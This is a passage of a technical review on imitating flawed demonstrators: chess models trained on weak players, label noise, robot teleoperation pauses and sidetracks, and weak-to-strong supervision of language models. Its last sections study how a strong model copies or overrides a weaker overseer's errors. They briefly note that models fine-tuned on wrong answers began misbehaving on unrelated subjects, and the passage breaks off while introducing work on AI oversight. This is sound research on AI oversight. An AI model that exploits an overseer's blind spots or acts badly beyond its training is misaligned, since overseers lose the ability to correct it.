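Sun and colleagues' weaker assumption covers random flips below 50%, decision errors on close calls, and lapses, but not a shared bias, which can make raters wrong more than half the time on some comparisons. Learning the right order of rewards is not always enough, because a system that acts under uncertainty also has to weigh their sizes. Suppose a robot gets 0 points for dropping a cup. A safe grip always earns 2 points, while a risky grip earns 5 half the time and drops the cup otherwise, so the risky grip is better on average, at 2.5 points. If raters toss a coin for 10% of their answers, and developers fit a plain Bradley–Terry model to comparisons of each successful grip with a dropped cup, the learned rewards for success are 1.7 for the safe grip and 2.8 for the risky one. The risky grip then averages only 1.4, and training will favor the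 safe one.

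## Chess players whose blunders differ: errors that imitation averages out

Some chess models trained only to imitate people play far better than anyone in their data, even though behavior cloning has no noise model and copies blunders along with everything else.

### A model that beats the players it copies

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transcendence* with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Theirs was tiny by chatbot standards, with 50 million parameters. They trained it to predict the next character in games from the free chess site Lichess, written out as text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6"). They gave it no board, rules or player ratings. One version learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500, roughly the site's average.

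Each version then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels whose Lichess ratings the researchers had measured. A version that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

The outcome depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how the program uses the probabilities a trained model gives to every possible continuation. At temperature 1, the program picks continuations at random with exactly those probabilities. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two versions reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the first one nearer 1450, which is still 450 points above the best player it learned from, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 93%. At temperature 1, neither version outperformed the players it learned from, and the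 third version did not do so at any temperature.

An older program, Maia 1, had already shown the effect. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post about the work, call it their main inspiration and say that it plays at around 1500 despite being trained on players rated 1100 to 1200. An announcement on the chess site, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, compared playing it to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

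### From an average to a vote

Averaging alone is not enough, as Zhang and colleagues prove. Suppose k players are equally represented in every position. A perfect imitator then gives each move its average probability across the players, so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the imitator can't beat the best player. It copies everyone's blunders as often as they occur.

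Lowering the temperature changes this. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P_τ(move) = P(move)^(1/τ) / (sum of P^(1/τ) over all moves)

Sampling at τ = 0.5, for example, squares every probability, which widens the most common move's lead. As τ approaches 0, that move's probability approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though the winning move needs only more votes than any other move, not more than half.

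Three players face the same position. Each plays the right move 37% of the time and otherwise plays a favorite blunder, which is different for each player. On average, they play the right move 37% of the time and each blunder 21% of the time. The right move is therefore the most common choice, even though every player usually gets the position wrong.

Now suppose two of the players favor the same blunder. No player has become worse, but the average now gives the shared blunder 42%, the right move 37% and the third player's blunder 21%.

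| Temperature | Right move, if all blunders differ | Right move, if two players share a blunder | The shared blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 38% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 36% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 22% | 78% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors but makes the model repeat a shared error consistently. With the shared blunder, the low-temperature model is worse than all three players, each of whom sometimes finds the right move. The damage is easy to miss at intermediate temperatures. The right move even gains a point at τ = 0.5, because the third player's blunder becomes rarer before the shared one becomes dominant.

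Zhang and colleagues also prove that the vote works in two simple cases. In the first, a single expert chooses at random a fixed share of the time, so the votes come from the same person on different occasions. In the second, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses everywhere else. A small informed minority can then decide the vote, provided that the others guess at random. For example, if one player in ten knows the right move and the other nine pick at random among 30 legal moves, the right move gets 13% of the votes and every other move gets 3%.

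### Blunders that players share

Real chess errors are only partly random. Maia's developers at CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, point out that if weak players mixed good moves with random blunders, nobody could predict the blunders. Yet Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, even when a player gives away a queen. A program that always plays the most likely move will repeat many of these predictable mistakes. According to the Lichess announcement, Maia still makes a lot of human-like blunders.

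A successor called Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input, so it can predict the most likely move at different skill levels in the same position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions where its predicted move is a blunder at the lowest level and the best move at the highest. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. If Maia-2's predictions for weak players are accurate, a vote among those players would pick the blunder in each of these positions. The collection doesn't show how common such positions are, because they were selected for this property.

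Jiao and colleagues also tested whether Maia-2 loses track of the important features of a position when it imitates a weak player, and it apparently doesn't. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the skill setting. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, using the best moves as targets. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions held out from training.

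So a model that has learned a shared blunder can still contain the information needed for a better move. But extracting that information took examples of the right answer, which voting among weak players doesn't supply. Maia-2 had also trained on strong players' games, so a model trained only on weak play might contain much less of that information.

Averaging can improve on only some of a player's moves. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, reports that Maia-3, the best current predictor of human moves, matches 57.1% of them. An imitator that plays the likeliest move can differ from an individual player only on the rest, and many of those are choices between two reasonable moves. Zhang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In 100 games by the 1000-rated version, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points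 per move, mainly because of relatively large improvements in a few positions, some above five points. With about 38 moves per game, avoiding a handful of serious blunders makes a big difference to the rating. The model's play was still far from perfect, matching Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

### Why the third version gained nothing

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the version trained on players rated up to 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player with added noise. To test this explanation, they looked at positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games and found that players' moves became less varied as the rating cap rose.

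This is weaker support than it looks. Players may agree more because they share blunders or because they find the right move more often, and the measure counts both as lower diversity. The measure also leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

Another possible explanation is that Maia has trouble copying the results of planning, because it picks moves without looking ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the weakest Maia models seem to outperform their players, but that the models improve much less from one rating level to the next than the players do. The strongest model, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, is clearly weaker than they are except in very fast games, where people have little time to think ahead. Stronger players presumably plan more deeply, which would make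 their moves harder to copy. When the models were allowed to search through possible continuations, they played better and also predicted human moves better. The best setting added 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for 1100-rated players and 1.1 points for 1900-rated ones.

Lack of search can't be a hard limit at this level, though. Badanin cites a 270-million-parameter network that reached a Lichess rating of 2895 without searching, after training on Stockfish's evaluations of moves. That network was larger and had much better information than a record of human moves. A 50-million-parameter model playing from text alone may simply be unable to get much above 1500 whatever it imitates, since all three versions finished near that level. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't separate these explanations, so the failure is poor evidence that 1500-rated players share more of their blunders than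 weaker players do.

### Simulated experts who know a fifth of the facts

Researchers can't control how many errors chess players share, so in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built artificial experts. They took a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking one entity to another, and gave the entities fictional names so that no model could already know the facts. They gave each expert its own copy of the graph, keeping a set share of the facts correct and changing the rest by swapping one entity for another of the same type, such as one country for another. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million short paragraphs, each generated from one expert's copy.

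With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert, as expected from the argument about averages.

The right answer is easier to identify when there are more experts. Of 100 experts, about 20 will give the right answer to a question, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones. With only five experts, there is a 26% chance that at least two know the right answer. Otherwise, it gets at most one vote and can at best tie with a wrong answer.

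Abreu and colleagues accept that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. They argue that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment they split the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a different level of knowledge in each. An expert wrote down a fact with probability

α × (expert's accuracy in that area) + (1 − α)

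At α = 0, experts write about everything equally, and at α = 1, they write in proportion to what they know. The researchers varied α between 0.8 and 1. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it came close to 100%, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

The simulated experts apparently got their wrong facts through separate random swaps, so the experiment does not directly test shared misconceptions. But the formula shows how the idea would apply to them. Suppose that 10 experts out of 100 know a fact and the other 90 all believe the same falsehood. If everyone writes about it, the falsehood wins by 90 to 10. The truth wins only if fewer than 10 of the 90 write. At α = 0.8, a fifth of them still write, and the falsehood wins by 18 to 10. At α = 0.9, a tenth of them write, and it loses by 9 to 10.

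The proof that plain imitation can't beat the best expert assumes that all experts are equally represented on every question. Selective writing also removes this assumption. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the average will be right 78% of the time, even without lowering the temperature. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, imitation can gain this kind of advantage only if the better expert on a question is, on the whole, the one who writes more about it.

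Developers might also try to weight the votes themselves by estimating each demonstrator's expertise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method for doing this and tests it on data in which only about 10% of the demonstrations are optimal. Expertise is hard to estimate at that level. The true values lay between 0.05 and 0.15, and the estimates' average errors ranged from about 0.03 to 0.13.

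None of these voting methods can produce an answer that no expert gives. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model to combine facts known to different experts, but it correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required this, compared with 20% for a crude shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered just over 60% correctly.

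### How large a lead the right answer needs

If errors spread evenly over all the wrong answers, the right answer can win with a very small share of the votes. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain neural networks trained on unlimited data with K possible labels still learn the best possible classifier, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. This limit is 50% for two labels, the same as for random flips of a rater's choices, and 90% for ten.

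Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, came close to that limit in practice. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one, and accuracy stayed above 90%. Because some random labels were right, the correct digit had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.9%.

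A lead that small takes a lot of data to detect. The three chess players with different blunders would need to supply about 90 moves in the same position for the right answer's lead over one particular rival to exceed two standard errors. The digits would need about 8,500 labels. Networks can pool evidence from many images of the same digit, but Rolnick and colleagues still found that networks needed more data as the correct labels were diluted.

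Chess models have to pool evidence too. After about move 16, most positions in Zhang and colleagues' data occur only once, so there are no repeated choices to count. The "vote" is the network's prediction of what players would do, based on positions it treats as similar. Averaging therefore works only if players' errors differ across that whole group of positions. If players regularly overlook long diagonal attacks by a bishop, the network can learn the same oversight even though no two of the positions are identical.

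Errors that cluster on one wrong action lower the limit. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give a condition that covers both the rate of errors and their concentration. Let η be the share of actions that come from error, and ρ the largest share of those errors that falls on any one action. The right action then has a probability of at least 1 − η, and no wrong action has more than η × ρ. The right action is sure to be the most common if 1 − η > η × ρ, or equivalently

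η × (1 + ρ) < 1

The three chess players have η = 0.63. When their blunders all differ, ρ is one third and the left side is 0.84, so the condition holds. When two of them share a blunder, ρ is two thirds, the left side is 1.05, and the condition fails.

This condition is enough for Sriraman and colleagues' method because the learner can ask the expert what to do in situations the learner itself has reached. With a fixed set of recordings, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, since few long recordings are free of errors and an early error changes every later situation. In one of their experiments, a simulated expert added 31 numbers step by step, with a 20% chance of going wrong at each step. After the first error, everything it wrote was random. By the twentieth step, only about 1% of its recordings were still correct. Behavior cloning learned nothing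 useful from these recordings, but a learner that followed its own most probable steps and consulted the same expert at each one reached perfect accuracy.

They also used a language model, run at temperature 4, as the expert on school mathematics problems. It solved none of them, but one version of their method still trained a smaller model to solve some. A high temperature makes a model's word choices far more erratic, but it doesn't change which word has the highest probability.

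## Robot demonstrators who pause, overshoot and explore

Averaging removes errors that different people make in different places. But people who steer a robot by remote control often hesitate, overshoot and correct themselves at the same points in a task, because those points are hard for everyone.

### Forty passers-by and an ice cream topping

In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined how untrained people steer a robot. The Tufts University team set up a robot arm in the atrium of a university building and recruited 40 passersby. Each participant used an Xbox controller to pick up one of four topping jars, carry it to a cup of ice cream and pour. They could practice for up to three minutes and then had one attempt.

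Fang and colleagues replayed the recordings in a simulator. Two robotics experts marked every stretch of behavior that fell short of the ideal, a third checked their labels, and a script found the pauses. The researchers call these stretches sidetracks and sort them into four categories, which match the classes of human error only loosely.

| Category | What it covers | Closest class of human error |
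|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Movements in several directions, often at the start, that have nothing to do with the task | None, if the person is trying out the controls on purpose |
| Mistake | A run of similar movements that doesn't help or does harm | A slip (wrong stick), a perceptual error (misjudged distance) or a true mistake (wrong belief about what a stick does) |
| Alignment | Back-and-forth movement that leaves the arm closer to its target | Usually none, though it may correct a perceptual error |
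| Pause | At least one second without any input | A lapse if attention wandered, otherwise time to react or plan |

Participants averaged 14.5 sidetracks, which took up 48% of the recorded time. Even so, 33 of the 40 completed the task. Developers who keep only successful demonstrations would therefore keep most of the sidetracks.

Alignment is more a way of coping with a difficult interface than an error. Each stick or button on the controller moved the arm along one axis, turned it about one axis or worked the gripper. While the arm was moving, participants used only one control 75% of the time. Someone who moves the arm along one axis at a time can't go diagonally toward a jar, so she approaches in steps and corrects as she goes. Most alignments (73%) began and ended within 10 centimeters of a jar or the cup.

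A better interface can remove much of this extra work. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) timed operators who picked an item off the floor and placed it on a table behind the robot. When operators used hand controllers for every part of the robot, the median time was 35.7 seconds. It fell to 16.7 seconds when a headset steered the base and head and software moved the waist.

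Fang and colleagues also report that 54.7% of sidetracks fell near a change of sub-task, such as the change from lifting the jar to carrying it. The windows they drew around these changes covered 40% of the time steps, so about 40% of sidetracks would have fallen there by chance. The clustering is moderate, but it contradicts the usual assumption that demonstrators' errors are independent of the task. The study covers one task and one kind of controller, and another interface would probably produce a different mix of sidetracks.

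### Which movements a robot copies

The Maniformer team measured what a robot learns from demonstrations with similar flaws, which Fang and colleagues could not do because they did not train a robot on their recordings. The Maniformer robot moved blocks with each arm in turn, and the team trained four policies (models that choose the robot's actions) on 100 demonstrations each. The share of demonstrations with pauses and detours was 0%, 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the policy. The flawed demonstrations had wrist paths 33% longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times as much jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes.

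The average demonstration path was 21.5 centimeters longer in the most flawed training set than in the cleanest. The robot's own path was 19.4 centimeters longer, so the policy reproduced about 90% of the added length, but only about 45% of the added jerk. Small jolts probably vary between demonstrations and partly cancel, while a detour is a coherent movement that the policy can learn. The policy was a version of π0.5, a large pretrained robot model that samples its movements from the distribution it has learned. It should therefore take a detour about as often as its demonstrators did, like a chess model at temperature 1.

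The robot trained on the most flawed demonstrations took 32.6 seconds to finish, 29% longer than the one trained on clean data. A success rate alone would not show this slowdown. The exact percentages may not carry over to other robots, because they come from one task and one type of policy.

### How a pause becomes a permanent stop

Copying a demonstrator's pause can stop a robot altogether, while copying a detour only wastes time. Many policies receive only the current camera images and joint positions. Suppose a demonstrator sits still for 2.8 seconds before starting, and the system records 30 frames a second. The recording then has 84 nearly identical frames that pair the starting scene with the action "stay." Only the next frame pairs that scene with a movement, so the policy learns that staying is right 84 times out of 85.

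When the robot runs on its own, the policy receives the starting scene and outputs "stay." The robot doesn't move, so the next image is the same, and the policy outputs "stay" again. The demonstrator's pause ended because she decided to begin, but nothing in the images showed that decision.

A policy that sampled actions with the learned probabilities would wait 85 frames on average before setting off, which reproduces the human delay. Always taking the most probable action, as majority voting does, removes scattered chess blunders, but here it would keep the robot from ever setting off.

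Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost robot arm. The demonstrations began with a motionless stretch that typically lasted 2.8 seconds. Diffusion Policy, which produces a short sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 trials. More demonstrations did not help because they contained the same pause. After training on 200, the policy still failed to start in 18 of 20 trials.

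Cowling then cut the motionless stretch from the start of each demonstration and retrained Diffusion Policy. It failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials, nine of them with policies trained on 12 demonstrations. Successes rose from 3 of 110 trials to 49 of 150. The two sets of trials took place on different days, but a policy that Cowling retrained on untrimmed demonstrations and tested alongside the new ones still failed to start in 9 of 10 trials.

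Predicting several actions at once should also help, because a long enough sequence extends past the pause to the first movement. In Cowling's tests, the ACT policy predicted 100 actions, or 3.3 seconds, and started in all 300 trials. Diffusion Policy predicted 48 actions and SmolVLA predicted 50, and both sequences were shorter than the typical pause. SmolVLA failed to start in 94 of 200 trials. But π0.5 also predicted 50 actions and never froze in 310 trials, so sequence length can't be the whole explanation.

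Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Diffusion Policy carried out 24 actions before taking in new images. In the last 24 of the 84 motionless frames, the demonstrator's first movement was at most 24 actions away, so a perfect imitator would start moving in about 29% of its 24-action sequences. A 30-second trial had room for 37 sequences, so the imitator would almost certainly have started moving during the trial.

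Lighting may explain part of the difference, since Cowling tested the robot in dimmer light than he recorded in. Five of the untrimmed Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 trials in brighter light and 2 of 50 in dim light.

### Pauses in the middle of a task

Developers can safely cut the motionless start of a demonstration, but pauses later in a task often come just before a difficult movement. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained policies on human demonstrations of nine simulated two-armed tasks. The policies idled at some point in 84.9% of failed trials. Their choices varied much less during idling than at other times, so they were repeating one ineffective action rather than wavering between several.

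Chen and colleagues removed very small actions from the training data and had the robot carry out 40 actions at a time instead of 20. Idling then appeared in only 3.5% of failures, but overall success often fell, even after extensive tuning. They suggest that small actions tend to occur where a task needs precision, so removing them makes the policy less precise. With long sequences, the robot also cannot react until the sequence ends.

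Their preferred remedy does not change the training data. When the robot idles, a program nudges the arms back toward their starting position, and the policy tries again from a slightly different place. This raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average. The gain is small compared with the 84.9%, which suggests that idling is often a symptom of another problem. In a test with a real robot hand, the training data came from an automated expert and contained no pauses, yet 90% of the failures included idling.

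Other developers use narrower filters. *Spa-Bench* (2026) describes cutting the motionless openings from 1,176 demonstrations, which removed about 6.9% of the frames. *SCAP* (2026) removes idle steps anywhere in a recording, but only if every joint turns less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper hardly moves. That limit should keep most slow, careful movements in the data.

### How small errors grow over a long task

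Sidetracks also make a task longer, which gives the policy more chances to err. A small error can put the robot in a situation slightly different from any the demonstrators reached, where the policy has less relevant training data and is more likely to err again. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that low error on recorded demonstrations therefore does not guarantee success once the robot acts on its own.

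In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations. The chance that its first error comes at step t is then at most ε. In the worst case the robot never recovers, so it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

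expected lost steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

Ross and Bagnell state the bound more loosely, as ε × T². Either way, doubling the length of a task can roughly quadruple the loss. If the robot recovers within k steps of each error, the loss is at most about ε × T × k, so doubling the task's length only doubles this bound.

The demonstrations at Tufts lasted 84 seconds on average, which is 420 steps at five recorded steps per second. Without sidetracks, they would have had about 218 steps. The table assumes that the policy errs once in 1,000 steps.

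| Steps in the task | Lost steps if each error costs one step | If the robot recovers within 10 steps | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 | 0.2 | 2 | 24 |
| 420 | 0.4 | 4 | 88 |
| 840 | 0.8 | 8 | 353 |

If the error rate stayed the same, removing the sidetracks would cut the worst-case loss from 88 steps to 24. For this reason, *TacMind* (2026) advises people who collect demonstrations to avoid redundant motion and unnecessary corrections. Recovery makes a much larger difference, since a robot that recovers within 10 steps loses at most about 4 steps of the full-length task.

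### Slips that teach a robot to recover

Behavior cloning can't learn a recovery that nobody demonstrates. A demonstrator who overshoots and comes back shows what to do when the gripper is two centimeters off target, which a flawless demonstrator never does. Some flawed demonstrations may therefore teach more than perfect ones.

DART, a method Laskey and colleagues published in 2017, uses this idea deliberately. *Outcome-Sensitive Motion Search for Impact-Aware Dexterous Catching* (2026) explains that DART disturbs an expert's demonstrations so that the training data include the kinds of situations a robot's own errors lead to. A computer adds random noise to the robot's movements while the expert steers, and the expert has to compensate. The policy learns from the expert's intended actions, so it is trained to copy the corrections but not the noise.

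A human slip is less useful because the data include the wrong action along with the correction. Slips should still help if they go in different directions while the corrections all lead back to the target.

*Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared smooth and deliberately imperfect demonstrations on six real-robot tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. For each task, skilled operators gave 100 demonstrations as efficiently as they could, and another 100 in which they slowed down near contact, made small corrections and sometimes approached off-center before recovering. The policy trained on the smooth demonstrations succeeded in 44.4% of trials, compared with 56.7% for the policy trained on the imperfect ones. On the two hardest tasks, success rose from 3.3% to 20%.

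The deliberate demonstrations also contained more frames of the difficult moments, which might explain the gain even if the recoveries didn't help. Liu and colleagues tested this by training on the smooth demonstrations but sampling the frames around contact more often. Success reached only 48.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from situations that the smooth demonstrations never showed.

The evidence is only suggestive. Each policy had 90 trials, so the success rates of 44.4% and 56.7% represent 40 and 51 successes, a difference that could be due to chance. But deliberate demonstrations also helped when the researchers trained π0.5, where success on the hardest tasks rose from 10% to 36.7%.

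These deliberate corrections look much like the alignment that Fang and colleagues observed. A filter that removed all four kinds of sidetrack would remove useful examples along with pauses and aimless movements. Developers can also ask operators to demonstrate recoveries. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (2026) describes operators who were supposed to keep moving and finish quickly. They also recorded several hundred demonstrations that started from positions where earlier policies had got stuck, and these were especially helpful for pulling wires and turning a knob.

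Choosing only perfect runs is itself a human error. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) traces several failures of novice teachers, such as leaving out situations the robot will meet, to a poor understanding of how and what a robot learns. In experiments with 30 and 36 novices, feedback and guidance improved teaching efficiency by roughly 170% to 180% over unguided teaching.

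### Operators of different skill

In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues released robomimic, a set of demonstrations and experiments that many later studies use. Six people with different levels of experience steered simulated robots, and the researchers labeled two of the people "better," two "okay" and two "worse." In a task called Square, which was to place a square nut on a rod, policies trained on the better pair's demonstrations succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for the worse pair's. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, the rates were 99% and 92%.

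Most of the difference on Square is due to slowness. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained new policies on the same recordings and let them run past robomimic's limit of 25 seconds. With 100 demonstrations from the worse pair, success rose from 35% within 25 seconds to 52% within 100 seconds. With 100 from the better pair, it rose only from 55% to 57%.

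Guo and colleagues also calculated how many demonstrations each pair would need for the same success rate. With a 25-second limit, the worse pair needed 1.55 times as many as the better pair. With a 100-second limit, they needed only 1.11 times as many. For moving the can, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the gap remained.

The two worse operators' demonstrations on Square lasted 1.93 times as long as the better operators'. Pauses explain little of this, because the ratio was still 1.81 after Guo and colleagues removed the nearly motionless steps. The worse operators moved more slowly and had to regrasp the nut more often. Policies trained on their demonstrations learned the slow pace too. When these policies succeeded with a single grasp, they took nearly twice as long to get from grasp to success as policies trained on the better operators' demonstrations.

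A training set split evenly between the two pairs of operators needed 13% more demonstrations than the value of each pair's data would predict, and extra time did not reduce this excess. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, less often than those trained only on the worse pair's data. This is probably because fast and slow operators respond to the same situation with different actions, which makes either style harder to learn.

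Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's still improved success. Two operators with different habits can thus be less useful together than their separate results suggest, even if neither makes many outright errors.

### Which flaws do the most harm

Developers have proposed many automatic scores for finding bad demonstrations. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compares these scores by adding known flaws to 40% of the demonstrations of a simple simulated task, in which a robot picks up an object and carries it to a goal.

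Some flaws were mild, such as shaky movements, tremor or a recording that stopped early. Policies trained on the full mixture succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 72.0% for policies trained only on clean demonstrations. A program that screened for unusual movement statistics removed enough flawed demonstrations to restore success to 71.3%. The drop to 55.3% shows that the flaws did not fully average out here, although Bedi suggests that such flaws do so as demonstrations accumulate.

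The other flaw was a wrong action at a critical moment: the gripper opened and dropped the object on the way to the goal. This reduced success from 62.7% to 36.0%, and filtering recovered much less of the loss. The best filter compared the arm's path in each demonstration with its path in similar ones, and raised success to 48.0%. Filters that used only the commands sent to the robot did not help. Choosing the smoothest demonstrations gave a success rate of 27.3%, because a movement can be very smooth even when the gripper releases the object too early.

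Bedi's network was trained to predict an average command, and an average of "open" and "closed" may not hold an object. A majority vote would have kept the gripper closed, since most demonstrations did. The exact figures are uncertain because each is an average of only three training runs. The two groups of policies trained only on clean demonstrations should have done about equally well, but their success rates differed by more than nine points.

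Smoothness can still be a useful measure when the bad demonstrations are also the jerky ones. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes ranking demonstrations by smoothness and tests the method on recordings by experts and lay people. It warns that even a small share of poor demonstrations can do disproportionate harm when developers fine-tune a pretrained policy.

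Some newer methods estimate how each demonstration affects what the policy learns. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) measures how much each one helps the policy predict a small set of trusted examples. This filtered out low-quality demonstrations, including failed attempts, and significantly improved the trained policies. *CUPID* (2025) instead trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it on the robot, and keeps the demonstrations estimated to have contributed most to the robot's success. It reports that choosing demonstrations by intuitive quality scores sometimes worked worse than choosing them at random.

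## Wrong answers taught to a capable language model

Most of the robot policies described so far had little information about their task beyond what people had shown them. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before developers fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. If one of those examples puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, the earlier text will have included the right answer many times.

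A capable language model taught wrong answers may ignore the demonstrator's errors and keep answering correctly, or it may copy them. It may also start to behave badly on subjects unrelated to the errors, as several models did in experiments from 2025 onward.

### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what a capable model does when its overseer knows less than it does. The OpenAI team used a small language model as the overseer. They trained this weak supervisor on correct answers and had it label new questions. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, errors included. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The three accuracies give the share of the performance gap recovered:

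share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student model that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0%, and one that does as well as a model trained on correct labels scores 100%. In a small test on photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and that model, or 41.5%.

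The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took millions of times more computing power to train than the smallest.

| Task | Share recovered with plain fine-tuning | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
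| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Comparisons of chatbot answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels, which still left most of the gap |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but they gained least on the comparisons, the task human raters do when developers train a chatbot.

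The confidence term reinforces the student's own prediction even when it contradicts the label. Like RIME, the filter for robot preferences, it helps only if the learner's prediction is better than the label. When the student was not much larger than its supervisor, the confidence term did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

### Which errors a student copies

Whether a student ignores the errors in its labels depends partly on when training stops. With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels exactly would reproduce every error. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying that point required correct labels.

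The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they copied errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of questions. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

To find out which errors are easy to copy, the team built artificial supervisors. One group saw only some of the features available to the students, so the students could reproduce their judgments exactly. These students hardly improved on their supervisors. When the team replaced those errors with random flips at the same rate, the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third test, the team added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with limited features. The student removed the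 random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

They also flipped the labels of only the longest questions, again matching the weak supervisor's error rate. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. A rater who misjudges long answers could produce a similar pattern.

The most extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Copying the supervisor then required no skill, and the average share recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80% to under 5%.

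One reason for caution about the better results is that small language models make errors that are apparently hard for larger ones to imitate, whereas human errors are common in the text that every large model learns from. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiments and human oversight of future systems.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in a simplified regression problem, mixing a biased supervisor's labels with biased earlier data generally can't yield the right function, even with unlimited data. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained by weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on correct labels. It cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when test questions differ from training questions, and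 proposes learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

### Supervisors and students that err alike

A student can correct a supervisor only where it would have answered differently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree on most questions anyway. They therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

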